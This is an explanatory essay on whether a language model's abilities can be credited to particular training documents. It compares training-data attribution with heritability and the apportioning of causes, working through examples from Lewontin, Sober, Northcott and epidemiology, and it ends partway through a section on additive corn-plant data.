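# Can a language model's abilities be credited to particular training documents? The comparison with heritability

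## What does it mean to credit an ability to training data?

A large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If a user types "mib, mibak; tove, tovak; ferl", a capable model will usually continue with "ferlak", even though the words and the ending were invented for this example. Identifying which training documents account for this ability is a problem in training-data attribution, the branch of machine learning that estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples or documents.

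Most of a language model's abilities come from pretraining. A developer collects a corpus, a body of text that may run to trillions of words, and has the model predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The weights stay fixed after training, and a user's prompts don't change them.

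A model can therefore reach a right answer in two ways. If a user asks only for the capital of Peru, the model has to answer from associations that training stored in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. The invented ending is a case of in-context learning, in which the model solves a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested the two separately in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using small models trained on sequences of handwritten characters with number labels. To test in-context learning, they used characters that the model had never seen and reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so the model could get the answer only from the context. To test in-weights learning, they kept the labels from training and left the queried character out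 of the context, so the model had to rely on its weights.

In-context learning, the ability to learn from a prompt, is hard to attribute to particular documents. An investigator who wants to explain how a model knows the capital of Peru can at least search the corpus for documents that mention Lima, but there is no obvious kind of document to search for with in-context learning. Chan and colleagues also point out that neither the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, nor its training objective is explicitly designed to produce this ability.

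### The retraining test

The plainest meaning of credit is a difference made. Train a model on the whole corpus, train it again without one document, and compare the two. Write D for the corpus, i for the document, and A(D) for the accuracy that a model reaches on a set of learn-from-the-prompt tasks after training on D. The leave-one-out effect of the document is then

A(D) − A(D without i).

A positive value means that accuracy falls when the document is missing. In *A Survey of Data Attribution* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues break every attribution into three choices of this kind: the behaviour to explain, the training entity that may get the credit, and the measure that links them. The score depends on all three, so the same document may well score high on invented word endings and low on invented translations.

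Nobody runs this test document by document on a large model. In *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic judged repeated retraining prohibitively expensive and instead used an approximation on models of up to 52 billion parameters. An approximation can turn out to measure a different quantity from the one intended. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) advises keeping the target separate from the method that estimates it. Retraining without the document is a target even if it is too expensive to carry out.

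### A document, a group, or a property of the corpus

According to Deng and colleagues, the vast majority of the literature credits individual training examples. Credit can also go to a group of documents, such as every cookery page or everything from one website. The retraining test also works for groups, with researchers leaving out the whole group and measuring the change. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the resulting change in the model's error on a test case as the natural ground truth. The usual shortcut is to score each example separately and add up the scores, which ignores the examples' joint effects.

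A recent study shows why researchers score groups of documents instead of single ones. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of the pretraining corpus support social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, a language model whose training text is public. The corpus contains about 1.26 billion documents, not counting duplicates. They found the scores of single documents too noisy, so they sorted web pages and similar text into 576 bins by topic and format (24 of each), sampled about 10,000 documents from each bin, and averaged the scores within it. Social reasoning and science reasoning drew on visibly different bins.

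Matlin and colleagues then made the model unlearn documents from high-scoring topics. Forgetting high-scoring literature, for instance, lowered performance on a social-reasoning benchmark more than forgetting randomly chosen documents on the same topic. They call this partial validation, which seems right, since it supports the claim that the regions matter. The averages are still not group effects in the retraining sense, because averaging single-document scores reduces noise but doesn't account for the joint effects of documents.

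An ability could also be credited to a corpus-level property, which is a statistical feature of the whole training set, or of its arrangement, that no single document has by itself. Two such properties matter most for in-context learning.

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to appear several times in one context and rarely elsewhere. For example, a local newspaper article about a failed bridge might name the engineer, Halvorsen, nine times in six hundred words, while the next ten thousand articles never mention her. A reader can count the nine mentions in that article alone, but has to check the other articles to know that the name is rare elsewhere.

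In a skewed class distribution, a few classes are very common and many are rare. In English prose, "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty, while "marzipan" may not appear in a million words. Such distributions often follow Zipf's law, a power law in which the frequency of the r-th most common item is proportional to 1/r^α. If the exponent α is 0, all words are equally common, and if it is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. According to Chan and colleagues, the exponent is close to 1 for many natural languages.

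They argue that properties like these drive in-context learning, and that it emerges in transformers when the training data are bursty and contain many rare classes. This claim is about training data but not about particular documents. Deng and colleagues' table of training entities, which runs from tokens and concepts through samples and groups to whole domains, doesn't include such properties either. To remove burstiness, an experimenter can't just delete a web page but has to build a second corpus in which the items are distributed differently, which means changing a great many documents at once.

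### Causes that work only together

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For example, a safe-deposit box with two locks, where the bank holds one key and the customer the other, opens only with both keys. If an open box counts as 1 and a shut one as 0, each key alone adds 0 and the two together add 1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, or 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

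Effects are additive when that difference is zero. If one person puts five coins in a jar and another puts in three, the jar gains eight coins, and it is clear how many each person contributed.

Whether causes are additive depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose one change doubles a firm's sales, a second triples them, and the two together multiply them by six. If sales start at $1 million, the changes add $1 million and $2 million separately but $5 million together, so they interact when sales are measured in dollars. On a logarithmic scale they are additive, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. Similarly, the effects of training documents can be additive when measured by a model's accuracy but not by its loss (the error that training reduces), or the reverse. A claim that documents do or do not interact is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

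*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) observes that the usefulness of one example, document or data source can depend on what other data the developer used. For example, a page of exercises may help only if other documents in the corpus use the same notation. Testing every such dependence directly is infeasible at full scale, because the 1.26 billion documents behind OLMo3-7B form about 8 × 10^17 pairs and far more groups of three.

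Documents can also substitute for one another. If the customer has a spare copy of her key, taking away either copy alone changes nothing, but taking away both locks her out. *ProxySPEX* (2025) calls interactions synergistic when a model needs the combined effect of several examples, and redundant when examples overlap, as near-duplicates do. A case study on a standard set of small pictures found both kinds.

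Redundancy bears on a strong claim by Zheng Dai and David Gifford about image generators, described in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). They found a way to run the removal test exactly. They built each generator from many components, trained the components on different slices of the data, and then switched off those trained on a given picture. Across 24 such generators, with training sets from 256 images to more than 160,000, the largest change that any one removal could make to an output shrank as the training set grew. At the larger sizes, they could often remove a picture, or every picture by one artist, and get the same output. Dai concludes that if the output stays the same when each piece of data is removed in turn, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece.

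This claim is hard to fault for single items, but it doesn't extend to all of them together. A box with a spare key can still be opened if either key is lost, but not if both are. Similarly, a generator with no training pictures would produce nothing worth attributing. It is still an open question whether influence fades in the same way in large language models.

### One trained model or many training runs

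The question of which documents account for a model's ability concerns one set of weights. The same dataset can yield different weights, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) emphasises, because training starts from random values and takes the documents in a random order. The differences extend to individual test cases. According to *f-INE* (2025), three widely used attribution methods give inconsistent scores when only the shuffling of the data changes, and someone who deletes seemingly unimportant data based on one run may see performance drop in the next.

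A second question concerns variation across models. If a laboratory trains a thousand models, each on a different random half of the corpus, and some learn from prompts much better than others, how much of the spread in their scores is associated with the presence or absence of a given document? The answer describes the whole collection of models and can differ from the answer for any one of them. For example, if the laboratory put a document into all thousand training sets, that document would account for none of the spread, even if every model would have failed without it.

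Biologists have long argued over a similar question about heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Like crediting an ability to training documents, heritability seems to divide credit among causes that work only together, in this case genes and environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plants that vary in height, where a statistical procedure yields a number between 0 and 1 for the population. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin distinguished these two kinds of analysis and set out the classic case against taking the number as a measure of what genes do, as readers are tempted to.

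In *Heritability*, Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) define heritability by comparing an individual with a hypothetical "non-identical twin" who has different genes but goes through exactly the same environment. They concede that no real experiment can arrange this. An engineer training a language model can come much closer by keeping the starting weights and the order of the data and swapping a single document, although Deng and colleagues list even the limits of floating-point arithmetic as a source of randomness between runs.

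No published work appears to have compared heritability with training-data attribution. The closest is *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (2024), in which Gao and Zhao base a method for explaining an outcome by its input variables on heritability, and apply it to income inequality by sex, race and education. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) also borrows from genetics, using "epistasis", the term for interaction between genes, to mean the joint effect of two neural network components minus the sum of their separate effects.

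Neither work deals with training documents, though one of Gao and Zhao's examples comes close. In it, two videos on a platform are identical because one is an unauthorised copy of the other. Gao and Zhao give all the credit to the original, though an equal split would seem sensible to someone who didn't know how the copy came about. Web text also contains many copies, and the retraining test would give an original and its copy about the same score.

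## Can an outcome be divided among causes that work only together?

Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one lays bricks while the other mixes mortar, it would be absurd to measure their shares by comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar. Lewontin finds it even more absurd to say what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and what proportion from water, or how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

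He concludes that whenever the causes of an event interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each of them a quantity of that event, and that only "utterly independent" causes would allow it. This applies to a single wall, plant or person. Geneticists can still ask how much of the variation among the plants in a field is due to their genes, and they do so with a statistical method called the analysis of variance.

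Lewontin also distinguishes this problem from choosing between rival explanations. A doctor may want to know whether a child is unusually short because of one rare faulty gene or because of an ordinary mixture of genes and living conditions, and evidence can, at least in principle, show which explanation is right. But every person's height results from both genes and environment, so those two are not rivals. In Lewontin's view, the old dispute over nature and nurture arose because people treated interacting causes as alternatives.

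The argument depends on the premise that interaction by itself makes counting impossible, and the example of the bricklayers gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose Ana lays 300 bricks a day alone and Ben lays 200. When they work side by side, each tries to outpace the other, and Ana lays 350 and Ben lays 250. Their efforts interact, because together they lay 600 bricks instead of 500. But only one person laid each brick, so an observer can still count how many Ana and Ben each laid.

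### Contribution and difference made

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted online in 2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from nearby masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from nearby charges, and a physicist adds the two.

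Sober distinguishes two questions about a cause: how much it contributed, meaning how much of the outcome it supplied, and how much difference it made, meaning how much the outcome would have changed without it. For the particle, both questions have the same answer. If gravity supplies 6 metres per second squared and electricity supplies 4 in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 10. Without gravity it would accelerate at 4, so gravity makes a difference of 6, which is also its contribution.

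A grower can find out how much difference a plant's genes made to its height, compared with the genes of another strain, by planting that strain in the same soil. But the question of how much of the height the genes contributed has no answer. Neither genes nor an environment can produce a plant alone, so no law gives a separate height for each that the grower could add together.

Sober uses imaginary "height particles" to describe a case in which we could say how much genes and environment each contributed to a plant's height. Suppose plants grew by stacking particles one centimetre tall, and genes and environment each delivered some of them. We could then find the genes' contribution by counting the particles they delivered. Sober calls for a common currency of this kind, a unit in which both causes supply the outcome, but real plants don't have one.

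His cannon example shows that the difficulty also arises outside biology. How far a cannonball flies depends on its speed as it leaves the barrel and on the angle of the barrel. Physics lets us calculate the distance precisely from the two together, but not how many metres came from each. Speed and angle don't contribute separate distances that can be added together, the way gravity and electricity contribute separate forces.

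### Is it interaction that prevents the division?

In a popular version of Lewontin's argument, credit can be divided among causes when they are additive but not when they interact. Sober instead holds that contributions can be compared when there is a common currency, whether or not the causes are additive. Two tests support his view, with one qualification.

The first test is whether contributions can be counted when causes interact. Suppose a plant has 145 height particles, each adding 1 cm, with 90 from its genes and 55 from a fertiliser, and that the genes would have delivered only 60 without the fertiliser. The causes interact, but the particles can still be counted, and the contributions of 90 and 55 add up to 145. The differences the causes make add up to 175 cm, because the plant would lose 85 cm without the fertiliser and 90 cm without the genes. This total exceeds the plant's height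 by 30 cm because it counts the interaction twice, once for each cause.

The other question is whether additive effects are enough to divide an outcome among causes that have no common unit. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2006) imagines corn plants whose heights are perfectly additive. Switching from the expensive strain to the normal one lowers the height by 5 cm with any of three fertilisers, and switching from the best fertiliser to the next best lowers it by 30 cm with any of three strains. A formula that adds a number for the strain to a number for the fertiliser fits every plant exactly. But it fits just as well if we subtract 50 cm from every strain's number and add 50 cm to every fertiliser's. We can therefore work out the differences between strains and between fertilisers from the heights, but not how much of a 145 cm plant's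 height came from its strain.

Northcott's plants, however, are additive only across the strains and fertilisers on his list. A defender of Lewontin could point out that a plant with no genes or no environment has a height of zero, so over the whole range the causes interact completely. If effects were additive over the whole range, including the absence of either or both causes, each cause would produce a definite amount by itself, and the two amounts would add up to the total. Lewontin may mean "utterly independent" in this strict sense. Additivity across only the alternatives someone has tried is much weaker and doesn't determine each cause's share of the height.

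Even with a common currency, a count can miss part of what an outcome depended on. Ana laid 50 of her 350 bricks only because Ben was beside her, but the count credits all 50 to her because it records only who laid each brick. The same limit would apply to the weight adjustments made during training if someone used them as a common currency for documents.

### Causes that make no difference

Sober uses a shooting to show that something can contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it. Sherlock Holmes shoots and kills his enemy Moriarty. Watson also has a revolver and would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot killed Moriarty, but it made no difference to whether he died. Sober concedes that a cause with a magnitude of zero sounds paradoxical, but replies that a cause need not be necessary for its effect.

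Watson's revolver made Holmes's shot dispensable. In *Cause and Context* (2016), the philosopher Alexander Kaiserman gives a case in which every person's contribution is dispensable. A company's executive committee has four members, and the chair has two votes while the others have one each. They vote unanimously not to replace some outdated equipment, which later injures an employee. If any one member, even the chair, had voted the other way, the motion would still have passed. So no single member's vote made a difference, although the injury resulted from the votes.

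Kaiserman still thinks the chair contributed more than the others, because she had two votes. This is plausible. Votes, much like the height particles in Sober's example, are a common unit in which every member supplied part of the majority. Comparing the committee's vote with the wear on the machine would be much harder, even though the injury depended on both.

Epidemiologists have faced the same problem with disease. *Causal models in epidemiology* describes a distinction that Greenland and Robins drew in 1988 between cases that an exposure helped to cause and cases that would not have occurred without it. For example, a workplace allergen may give someone asthma this year that would otherwise have developed some years later. The allergen helped to cause the illness, but comparing how many exposed and unexposed workers eventually develop asthma would not show this. The usual methods therefore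 tend to underestimate how many cases an exposure helped to cause, by an unknown amount.

### Northcott's single formula

Northcott doubts that there are two kinds of causal importance. He defines the efficacy of a cause C as

E(C & W₁) − E(C₀ & W₀),

where E is the level of the effect, C₀ is an alternative to C, and W₁ and W₀ are the background conditions in the two cases. The background should stay the same as far as possible, as in a controlled experiment. The leave-one-out effect has this form too, with training on the rest of the corpus as the alternative.

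Northcott applies the formula to a single corn plant, the 145 cm one grown from the expensive strain with the best fertiliser. He first chooses alternatives under which nothing would grow. If the plant had the same genes but were in interstellar space, its height would be zero, so the efficacy of its environment is 145 − 0 = 145 cm. If it had the same environment but no working genes, its height would also be zero, so the efficacy of its genes is also 145 cm.

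The two causes' individual efficacies, 145 cm each, can't be added to give 290 cm, because they are answers to different questions. Northcott argues that the causes' joint efficacy has to be calculated separately, by removing both at once, and that this also gives 145 cm. No calculation credits any cause or combination of causes with more than the plant's full height.

The results change when the alternatives are the other seeds and fertilisers the grower could have used. With the same fertiliser, the other two strains would have reached 140 cm and 135 cm, which average 137.5 cm. With the same strain, the other two fertilisers would have given 115 cm and 85 cm, which average 100 cm. The strain therefore made a difference of 7.5 cm, and the fertiliser 45 cm.

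So Northcott can say both that genes and environment were equally indispensable and that the choice of fertiliser mattered more than the choice of strain, because the two statements compare what happened with different alternatives. In his view, this means there is no need for two concepts of causal importance, and whether genes or environment mattered more depends on what else the grower might have planted or applied. If the other seeds available had been dwarf strains that grew to only 60 cm, the strain would have made a difference of 85 cm, more than the fertiliser did.

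The formula also gives both answers about Holmes, depending on what we decide Watson does in the alternative where Holmes doesn't shoot. If a death counts as 1 and survival as 0, Holmes's shot has an efficacy of 1 − 0 = 1 if Watson doesn't fire either, and 1 − 1 = 0 if he does. Northcott admits that it is unusual to assume that Watson holds his fire. On David Lewis's account of such "what if" questions, the best known in philosophy, a world in which Holmes doesn't shoot would normally be one in which Watson does.

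Height particles raise a similar difficulty. The fertiliser in the earlier example delivered 55 particles, but removing it reduced the total by 85, because the genes also delivered 30 fewer. To get 55 from Northcott's formula, one has to remove the fertiliser while keeping the genes' deliveries at 90, which requires knowing how the plant grew and where each particle came from. The formula can therefore express a contribution only when there is already some way to trace one. Northcott's account seems right as a definition of difference made, but it doesn't make Sober's question about contribution unnecessary.

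### How shares of a disease can exceed 100%

Public health researchers often want to know how much of a disease is due to smoking, diet or working conditions. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction, which Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines as

(P(D) − P(D | unexposed)) / P(D),

where P(D) is the risk of disease in the whole population and P(D | unexposed) is the risk among people without the exposure. If removing the exposure would bring everyone's risk down to that of the unexposed, the fraction is the share of cases that would disappear.

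The shares of a disease attributed to different causes don't have to add up to 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) shows this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 12 among those who both smoke and drink alcohol, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink and 1 among those who do neither. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases among them, or 75%. If they had never drunk, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and are counted under each.

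A larger example makes the double counting visible. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine 1,000 people who smoke and have been exposed to asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. On the assumption that neither exposure ever prevents the disease or makes the other unnecessary, the cases divide as follows:

| What the case needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1 |
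| Asbestos only | 4 |
| Smoking only | 9 |
| Both exposures | 21 |

Removing smoking would prevent 9 + 21 = 30 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 4 + 21 = 25 cases, or 71% (the manuscript misprints this as 61%). The two percentages add up to 157%, though removing both exposures would prevent only 34 of the 35 cases. The 21 cases that needed both exposures are counted in both calculations, and subtracting them once from 30 + 25 gives 34.

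Such totals have no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland recall an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages already attributed to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left. The figure may have been too high, but this objection was mistaken, because smoking and asbestos at work can both help cause the same case of cancer.

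A total of exactly 100% also doesn't prove that causes act separately. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill if exposed to either of two hazards and one who falls ill only if exposed to both. Each hazard alone makes one of the two people ill (50%), and the two hazards together make both people ill (100%). The interactions in the two people run in opposite directions and cancel out, so the averages are additive even though neither person's response is.

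### Shares that add up by design

One way to make shares always add up to 100% is to give the combination a share of its own. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (2023) proposes doing this with "causal pie weights", which credit different classes of joint causes. In the lung cancer example, this kind of accounting would assign 60% of cases to smoking and asbestos together, 26% to smoking without asbestos, 11% to asbestos without smoking and 3% to neither. It counts no case twice, but it doesn't divide the 60% between smoking and asbestos.

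Another way to divide an outcome is to credit every case to a single cause. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares health losses across countries, assigns one immediate cause to each unit of lost health. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (2026) objects that this makes the causes look independent. If they were, eliminating one would reduce the loss by exactly the amount assigned to it, and that is rarely the case.

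Kaiserman offers a more principled method for dividing an outcome among the causes that together brought it about. Each cause's share is the probability of the outcome given that cause alone, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. Suppose a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together caused a crash, and the probability of a crash was 0.3 given the drunkenness alone and 0.1 given the rain alone. The drunkenness's share is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and the rain's is 25%.

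These percentages have a definite meaning, so people can sensibly divide credit among interacting causes. But the percentages measure how close each cause came to being enough by itself, and Kaiserman says that the drunkenness did not cause three quarters of the crash. They also depend on which causes are counted. If the design of the tyres and the slope of the road are included, the driver's share shrinks, though nothing about the driver or the crash has changed.

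### Stating the contrast

Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that dividing causation among several factors is meaningless, both for understanding how the causes work and for predicting what an intervention would do. He is right about shares given without an explanation of what they measure, such as the claim that genes supplied 60 cm of a 145 cm plant. Genes and environment have no common unit in which each contributes height, so no measurement could show that the right figure was 60 cm rather than 80 cm. The claim that science articles supplied 40% of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt has the same defect, unless whoever makes it says what the 40% measures.

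A claim about how much difference a cause made is meaningful only if it states the alternative. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, which appear only in certain strains of fowl that eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in just one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, attributes the trait to diet. Both farmers are right about their own comparisons, but those comparisons don't show what share of the yellow is due to genes.

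The alternative also has to be specific. Levine points out that eliminating obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from eliminating it through liposuction, so the number of deaths obesity accounts for depends on how it is removed. Removing a document from a corpus is ambiguous in the same way. A developer can train on the shorter corpus or replace the document with another, and if the replacement teaches the same thing, the model may lose ability only when trained on the shorter corpus.

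## What does heritability measure, and why is it not a share of the cause?

Heritability describes a population, not an individual. Geneticists calculate it from the variance of a trait, which is the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean. If three plants are 5, 10 and 15 cm tall, their mean is 10 cm and their variance is (25 + 0 + 25)/3, or about 16.7 cm². Variance is useful because when two sources of variation are independent and additive, their variances add up to the total.

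The analysis of variance divides the variation among its sources. Lewontin writes the model behind it as

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e,

where Y is one plant's height, m is the mean of all the plants, G is the mean of the plants with the same genotype (genetic make-up), and E is the mean of the plants in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the amount by which plants of that genotype in that environment depart, on average, from the sum of the two separate deviations. The last term, e, is error, which covers mismeasurement and accidents of growth. If every genotype grows equally often in every environment, the variances of the four terms add up to the total:

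V(total) = V(genetic) + V(environmental) + V(interaction) + V(error).

Broad-sense heritability is a trait's genetic variance divided by its total variance. Breeders more often use narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the additive part of the genetic variance.

Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, imagine two genotypes growing at three temperatures, with equal numbers of plants in each combination and no error. They work through two versions, which differ only in how the second genotype responds to temperature:

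| Height of plants | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1, both versions | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Genotype 2, additive version | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Genotype 2, interacting version | 27 | 20 | 13 |

In the additive version, the genotypes average 10 and 20, which gives a genetic variance of 25. The temperatures average 10, 15 and 20, which gives an environmental variance of 16.7. The total is 41.7, so the heritability is 25/41.7, or 0.6.

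A heritability of 0.6 doesn't mean that genes supplied 60% of any plant's height. If every plant were 100 units taller, the heritability would still be 0.6. Lewontin complains that people who use the analysis of variance switch, almost without noticing, from discussing a plant's height to discussing its distance from the average.

The 60% still has a causal meaning here. If a grower replaced every plant of genotype 2 with one of genotype 1, or the reverse, the variance in height would fall from 41.7 to 16.7, a drop of 60%. So when effects are additive, and genotypes and environments are independent, heritability is the proportion by which the variance would fall if all the plants had the same genotype. It measures the effect of genotype on the spread of heights, not on the height of any one plant.

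### When the response to temperature depends on the genotype

Each row of the table is a norm of reaction, the list of traits that one genotype develops across a range of environments. On a graph, the norms are parallel lines in the additive version but cross in the interacting version, because genotype 1 grows taller as the temperature rises and genotype 2 grows shorter.

The total variance is now 49.7, of which 25 is genetic, 24 is interaction and only 0.7 is environmental. Yet temperature changes the height of genotype 1 by 10 units and that of genotype 2 by 14. The environmental share is small because these changes run in opposite directions and nearly cancel when averaged over the two genotypes. It is therefore a poor measure of how much temperature matters to these plants.

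Heritability is 0.503 in this version, but it no longer predicts what would happen if all the plants had the same genotype. The variance would fall by 66% if they all had genotype 1 and by 34% if they all had genotype 2. In the 1930s, the biologist Lancelot Hogben raised this objection with R. A. Fisher, who had introduced the analysis of variance. Fisher replied that he thought he saw the point, and that his analysis considers only additive effects.

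Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. Temperature accounts for about 1% of the variance in the interacting plants' heights, but keeping it constant could more than double that variance or remove nearly all of it. If the grower kept all the plants at temperature 1, they would be 5 or 27 units tall, and the variance would rise to 121. At temperature 3, they would be 15 or 13 units tall, and the variance would fall to 1.

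Lewontin illustrated the same possibility with graphs and used it to argue against the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen. Jensen had explained environmental variance as the variance that would remain if all genetic variation were removed. Lewontin answered that nobody can predict the remaining variance without knowing the norms of reaction, how common each genotype and environment is, and which of them will be fixed or eliminated.

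Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin himself could be careless about interaction. In a later book, Lewontin described two inbred strains planted in the same series of soils and called the gap between them entirely genetic, because both had grown in the same conditions. Taylor put rough numbers on Lewontin's drawing. One strain reached heights of 4, 7, 2 and 1 in four soils, while the other reached 3, 3, 1 and 1. The gap is 1, 4, 1 and 0, so it depends on the soil as well as the genes. In Taylor's calculation, the soil accounts for 69% of the variance, the strain for 15% and the interaction for 15%.

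Real norms of reaction are hard to measure because the same genotype must be grown in several environments. Some of the best-known data come from Dobzhansky and Spassky (1944), *Genetics of Natural Populations. XI*. Lewontin plots their results for fruit flies carrying two copies of the same fourth chromosome, sampled from a natural population. His graph shows larval viability at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C, with one line for each chromosome. A few chromosomes led to poor viability at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. Most of the others responded to temperature in different ways, and their lines cross. Lewontin and a student later found that strains of the same species also differed in how temperature affected bristle number.

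These experiments show that interaction can be substantial even for simple traits, but they don't settle how common it is in human behaviour. Taylor adds that the temperature graphs make the problem look easier than it is for people. An experimenter can vary a fly's surroundings along one scale, but the differences between childhoods don't fit on a single scale.

### The same disorder in three populations

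Lewontin points out that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still respond completely to a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, he says, nobody could ever cure an "inborn error of metabolism". People with phenylketonuria, one such inherited disorder, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein in food, but a special diet started early can prevent most of the resulting brain damage.

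A simplified disorder of this kind shows how much heritability can change while the biology stays the same. Suppose people fall ill if they have a certain genotype and eat an ordinary diet, and otherwise stay well. The genotype has frequency p, the diet has frequency q, and the two are independent. If illness counts as 1 and health as 0, the mean is pq, which is the proportion of people who are ill, and the total variance is pq(1 − pq).

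People with the genotype fall ill with probability q, and people without it never do. These groups make up fractions p and 1 − p of the population, and their average rates of illness differ by q. The variance between two groups is the product of their fractions times the squared difference between their averages, so the genetic variance is p(1 − p)q². Similarly, people on the ordinary diet fall ill with probability p and others never do, so the environmental variance is q(1 − q)p². Subtracting both from the total variance leaves an interaction variance of p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

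With invented frequencies, the shares come out as follows:

| Population | Genetic | Environmental | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare genotype (p = 0.01), common diet (q = 0.99) | 99.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Common genotype (p = 0.99), rare diet (q = 0.01) | 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Both at one half | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The rare-genotype and common-genotype populations even have the same rate of the disorder, 99 cases per 10,000 people. In all three populations, the disorder requires both the genotype and the diet, so removing either would prevent every case. A health minister who took a heritability of 99% to mean that diet hardly matters would reject a change in diet that could eliminate the disorder.

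The heritability in this example is (1 − p)q / (1 − pq), where p is the proportion of people with the genotype and q is the proportion who eat the ordinary diet. When the genotype is rare, heritability is close to q. If q fell from 99% to 50%, heritability would fall from about 99% to about 50%, even though nobody's genes had changed.

The outcome depends on the ordinary diet, but where nearly everyone eats that diet, it accounts for almost none of the variation. The same is true of the document that a laboratory put into all its training sets.

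### Is a local result still about causes?

Lewontin calls the analysis of variance local because its results depend on which genotypes and environments a population contains, and in what proportions. A small genetic variance may mean that genes have little influence on the trait, or that everyone carries the same version of the genes that influence it. The analysis can't distinguish these cases because it measures genetic and environmental effects in units of the trait, such as centimetres of height, and doesn't measure how much the genes or environments themselves differ.

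In *Heritability, causal influence and locality* (2019), the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat accepts that heritability is local but argues that it can still be causal. In Bourrat's example, three genotypes have no effect on skin cancer and a fourth raises the risk. The heritability of skin cancer is zero in a population with only the three harmless genotypes, and positive in a population where the fourth replaces one of them. Genotype could make a difference to cancer risk in either population, but only in the second do people actually have genotypes that differ in their effect on that risk.

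For Bourrat, heritability describes the differences that actual variation makes. The underlying causal relationship may hold only over a narrow range of conditions, but scientists outside physics accept many such relationships as causal. For example, sunlight may cause more cancer in people who eat few antioxidants. Rejecting every causal claim that depends on background conditions would mean giving up much of biology and social science.

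Bourrat's defence works for the disorder in the last example. Where the genotype is rare and the diet common, patients differ from healthy people mainly in their genes. This is a fact about causes in that population, and a doctor may need to know it when deciding whom to test. But it doesn't mean that genes are 99% of the cause of anyone's illness, and it doesn't show what a new diet would do.

The philosopher Neven Sesardic also argues that a local causal analysis is still a causal analysis. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, finds this convincing but is more doubtful about his claim that researchers can extend results to similar environments even without additivity. Sesardic reasons that the less two populations differ, the more alike their heritabilities should be. This holds for the imaginary disorder, whose heritability falls to 90% if the ordinary diet becomes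 slightly less common, from 99% to 90%. But there we know that diet is the part of the environment that matters. Oftedal objects that for a trait like IQ it is hard to judge which environments are similar, and families of the same social class may differ in ways that turn out to matter.

Using heritability within groups to explain a difference between them is even riskier. In 1969 Jensen inferred from the high estimated heritability of IQ among white people that the average IQ gap between white and black Americans was due largely to genes. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) recounts two plant examples that Lewontin used in reply. If two populations are each completely inbred but genetically different from each other, heritability is zero within each, yet the difference between them may be entirely genetic. In the other example, all the variation within each population is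 genetic, but the difference between them can be entirely environmental, for instance because one grows in poorer soil. Heritability within the groups gives no information about the cause of the gap.

### Corn plants without interaction

Heritability can mislead even when effects are perfectly additive. Northcott shows this with the imaginary corn plants from which he calculated the effects of strain and fertiliser on a single plant. Their heights in centimetres are:

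| Strain | SuperGro | FastGro | Green | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 | 115 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 | 105 |
| Mean | 140 | 110 | 80 | 110 |

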